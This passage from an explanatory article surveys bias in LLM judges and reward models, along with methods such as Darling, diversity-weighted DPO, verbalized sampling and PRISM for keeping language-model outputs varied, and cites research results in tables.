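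The researchers measured bias as the rank correlation between a text's log-probability and the judge's rating minus the human rating. A positive value means the judge overrates probable text. One task used sentences that programs had written from database entries, and the other used grammar corrections.

| Judge and task | Bias, before and after | Agreement with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
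| GPT-3.5, sentences from data | .38 → .32 | .48 → .58 |
| Llama 2, sentences from data | .17 → .02 | .40 → .46 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar corrections | .43 → .37 | .45 → .52 |
| Llama 2, grammar corrections | .21 → .18 | .48 → .52 |

Every figure improved, but only GPT-3.5's increase in agreement on the first task was statistically significant. Most of GPT-3.5's bias also remained. The method needs human ratings for each task, and eight examples may not fit in the prompt if the texts are long.

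Some of the measured bias may also come from judges overlooking omissions. Ohi and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every added word. A sentence that leaves out a fact is usually shorter, and therefore more probable, so a judge that misses the omission will overrate the sentence and seem to favor probable text. This would fit GPT-3.5's results on sentences generated from data, where the bias was .40 for covering all the data and only .26 for fluency. Ohi and colleagues instead suggest that probability distorts fluency ratings less because it is closely related to fluency.

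Two newer methods correct other biases. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) subtracts a judge's bias toward certain numbers from its scores. The judge first generates random numbers. If it produces 7 three times as often as it should, the method lowers the 7's internal score by up to about ln 3, or 1.1, when the judge rates a text, depending on the correction strength developers choose. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has judges criticize their own verdicts and then decide again. It tests seven biases, including preferences for longer answers and confident wording, but not a preference for predictable text.

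### Questions in place of one score

A rubric splits an overall verdict into separate criteria. A judge might rate a story's plot, consistency and originality one at a time, so an unusual story can earn credit for its originality. Gehrmann notes that Google's developers describe rubric-based scoring as an important part of training Gemini 2.5.

But rubrics don't necessarily change what a judge prefers. Gehrmann cites research in which more detailed instructions barely changed LLM judges' performance, which suggests that the judges rely on standards they already learned. Pombal and colleagues found that judges passed their own failing outputs even when the rubric's criteria were objective. The question-based LiTransProQA recognized human literary translations better than earlier metrics did, but it later scored machine translations of new novels above the human ones. Rubrics also need clear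 definitions, and according to Gehrmann, even a common term such as "hallucination rate" can have widely different meanings.

### Rewarding answers that are good and different

Developers can also reward a language model for variety during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the score to

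reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

They call the method Darling. A reward model measures quality, and a separate classifier decides whether two answers mean the same.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a request for a joke. Eight are versions of one good joke, one is a different good joke, and one is nonsense.

| Answer | Quality | Share that differ | Quality + difference | Quality × difference |
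|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good joke | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Rare good joke | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare nonsense | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Both formulas rank the rare good joke first. But with addition, the nonsense scores higher than the common good joke because it gets a full point for being different. The group's average is 1.11, so training would discourage the common joke more than the nonsense. With multiplication, difference counts only in proportion to quality, so a worthless answer scores zero however original it is.

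Multiplication works this way only if a score of zero means "worthless". If every quality score were one point higher, the products would be 0.40 for the common joke and 1.10 for the nonsense. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero, so developers have to choose the scale carefully.

The choice of formula mattered less than the example suggests. When Li and colleagues put quality and difference on a common scale and added them instead of multiplying, the model did slightly worse on one test of general chat, winning 53.2% of comparisons against 55.2%. It did slightly better on creative writing (69.2% against 68.8%) and on hard prompts. This is possibly because a well-trained model seldom writes nonsense, so a formula that overrates nonsense rarely does harm.

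These are the main results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column shows how many answers to a prompt differed in meaning.

| Training | General chat, win rate | Creative writing, win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Rare good against common poor answers | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
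| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, while Darling kept them all. Li and colleagues also report that Darling improves quality, but much of that improvement comes from omitting a step in GRPO. That step divides score differences by their spread within the group, which can magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal answers. When quality-only training also omits it, Darling's lead shrinks to 2.6 points on general chat and 0.7 on creative writing.

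The count of distinct answers may also overstate Darling's diversity, because Li and colleagues trained Darling's classifier on the same human annotations as the classifier used in the test. The mathematics results don't have this problem, since a program checked the answers. A small Qwen model solved 61.0% of competition problems at least once in 128 attempts with Darling, compared with 53.4% with quality-only training. Its accuracy on a single attempt was also higher with Darling, at 26.9% compared with 23.4%.

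A poorly chosen measure of difference can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for new four-word sequences instead of new meanings, it learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 22.5%.

### Giving more weight to unusual examples

Developers who train on existing preference pairs can modify DPO to encourage variety. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) weighted each pair by how much the preferred answer differs from other answers to the same prompt. A pair with a difference of 0.9 gets three times the weight of one with 0.3. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the resulting texts were 23% more diverse, with quality scores 5% lower. Since the weights don't change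 which answer in a pair counts as better, they can't help an unusual answer that raters wrongly rejected.

Ismayilzada and colleagues extended the weight to include more aspects of creativity:

weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Developers can safely add a score for difference to the score for quality here, because the sum only determines how much the model learns from an answer that people had already preferred, and people would seldom prefer nonsense.

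The training raised the scores for novelty, diversity and surprise, but the researchers used the same formulas to train and to test. They also collected 320 human comparisons, in which people judged the version without the quality term more creative than all four baseline models. This is weak evidence, because the comparisons covered only four prompts from one task. With five versions and four baselines, each pairing had about 16 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. The researchers also noticed that the new models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Some of the training data came from tests of malevolent creativity.

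Other methods reward variety across a group of answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives little credit for near-duplicates. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model on more creative writing and then rewards it for varied groups of stories.

These rewards can only preserve the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are counted. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only variety among valid outputs, and by that measure post-trained models are more diverse than their base models.

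### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get more variety from a trained model by changing the prompt. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, a user asks for "5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities" instead of one joke. The idea is that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list, rather than the single most typical joke. When a model was repeatedly asked for one US state, it named California or Texas most of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, it gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

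On creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. But much of this gain came from asking for a list. The table gives the average diversity across models, from 0 to 100, and the average rating by people, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
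| Poems, measured diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic measure, asking for a plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain. People saw a similar pattern for jokes, but for stories they noticed almost no improvement unless the prompt also asked for probabilities.

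Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that the probabilities added little or nothing when the prompt asked for every answer the model could think of. They collected 200 answers to each open-ended question and added up the quality scores of the distinct ones. These are the totals as a share of the maximum possible:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
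| List all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Wording based on the original method | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses at a time and measured how much they differed, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and also took quality into account. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from the method, and Liu and colleagues tested only two older models. Still, a user who wants many good answers can leave out the probabilities.

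Asking for a long list of answers increases variety but can lower quality. When Liu and colleagues had a randomly chosen model write 50 answers to each question, it produced 13.7 distinct answers if it gave one at a time and 27.8 if it listed them all. Average quality was 4.9 out of 10 for single answers and 3.7 for lists, and later answers in a list tended to score lower than earlier ones. On another set of questions, answers in long lists were about a third as long as single answers. A Skywork reward model scored quality, so if it underrates unusual answers, the true drop in quality could be smaller.

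Changing the model can work better than changing the prompt. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on several different good answers per prompt and added random noise to part of the input. The models learned to write different answers when the noise differed. In a test with a small Qwen model, story diversity was 30.2 with ordinary prompts, 42.1 with verbalized sampling and 41.4 with PRISM. LLM judges scored quality at 36.1, 42.3 and 51.0 respectively. Some of PRISM's advantage comes from imitating other models' stories, since ordinary fine-tuning alone raised quality to 43.7.

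Other researchers have tried to recover some of the base model's variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some layers of the base model back into the trained one, which increased diversity even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to switch to a style closer to the base model's for parts of its answer. People rated its stories more creative than the ordinary chatbot's in 70.3% of cases.

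All these methods produce more candidates, but if the same biased evaluator then chooses among them, it may discard the unusual answers again.

### Which translation practices have spread to reward models

Translation researchers have developed several practices that make an evaluator's biases easier to notice. Reward-model developers have adopted some of them, mostly in part.

WMT's yearly competition tests metrics on new translations, before participants see the human ratings. Reward-model developers also compare their models on shared tests, but these are mostly public benchmarks with fixed questions, which developers can fit without meaning to. RewardBench has refreshed its questions only once, in its second version. A yearly contest may be harder to organize for reward models. Gehrmann points out that many of them reflect one company's rules, for instance on which requests to refuse,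 and that the best methods may therefore stay private.

Translation tests also showed that it helps to include unlike systems and human work, since the 2005 evaluation revealed BLEU's bias only because one entry was so different. Jiang and colleagues similarly sampled chatbot answers in a way that favored less common ones. Human writing has so far been used more to train evaluators than to test them. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained a reward model on people's creative responses, and Raychev and colleagues trained a judge on Reddit stories, but neither study tested whether its evaluator treats human and machine writing equally.

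Researchers now often test quality with a different evaluator from the one used in training, but they do so less often for diversity. Li and colleagues trained with a reward model called Athene and tested quality with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their diversity classifier shared its training data with the test. Ismayilzada and colleagues reused their own formulas but also ran an outside test of novelty, on which their models did well. A separate evaluator is only a partial safeguard, because metric interference can also occur between related evaluators.

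Translation researchers have recommended retiring old evaluators more often than they have done it, as BLEU's long dominance shows. Gehrmann thinks they should learn from reward-model developers, who switch to better models as they appear, but warns that reward modeling could also settle on outdated defaults. There are already signs of this. PRISM still used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges in 2026. That year, Liu and colleagues measured quality with a 2024 Skywork reward model, the same one Ismayilzada and colleagues had used for the quality term in training. If that model prefers familiar text, the preference could affect both what language models learn to write and how researchers grade the results.
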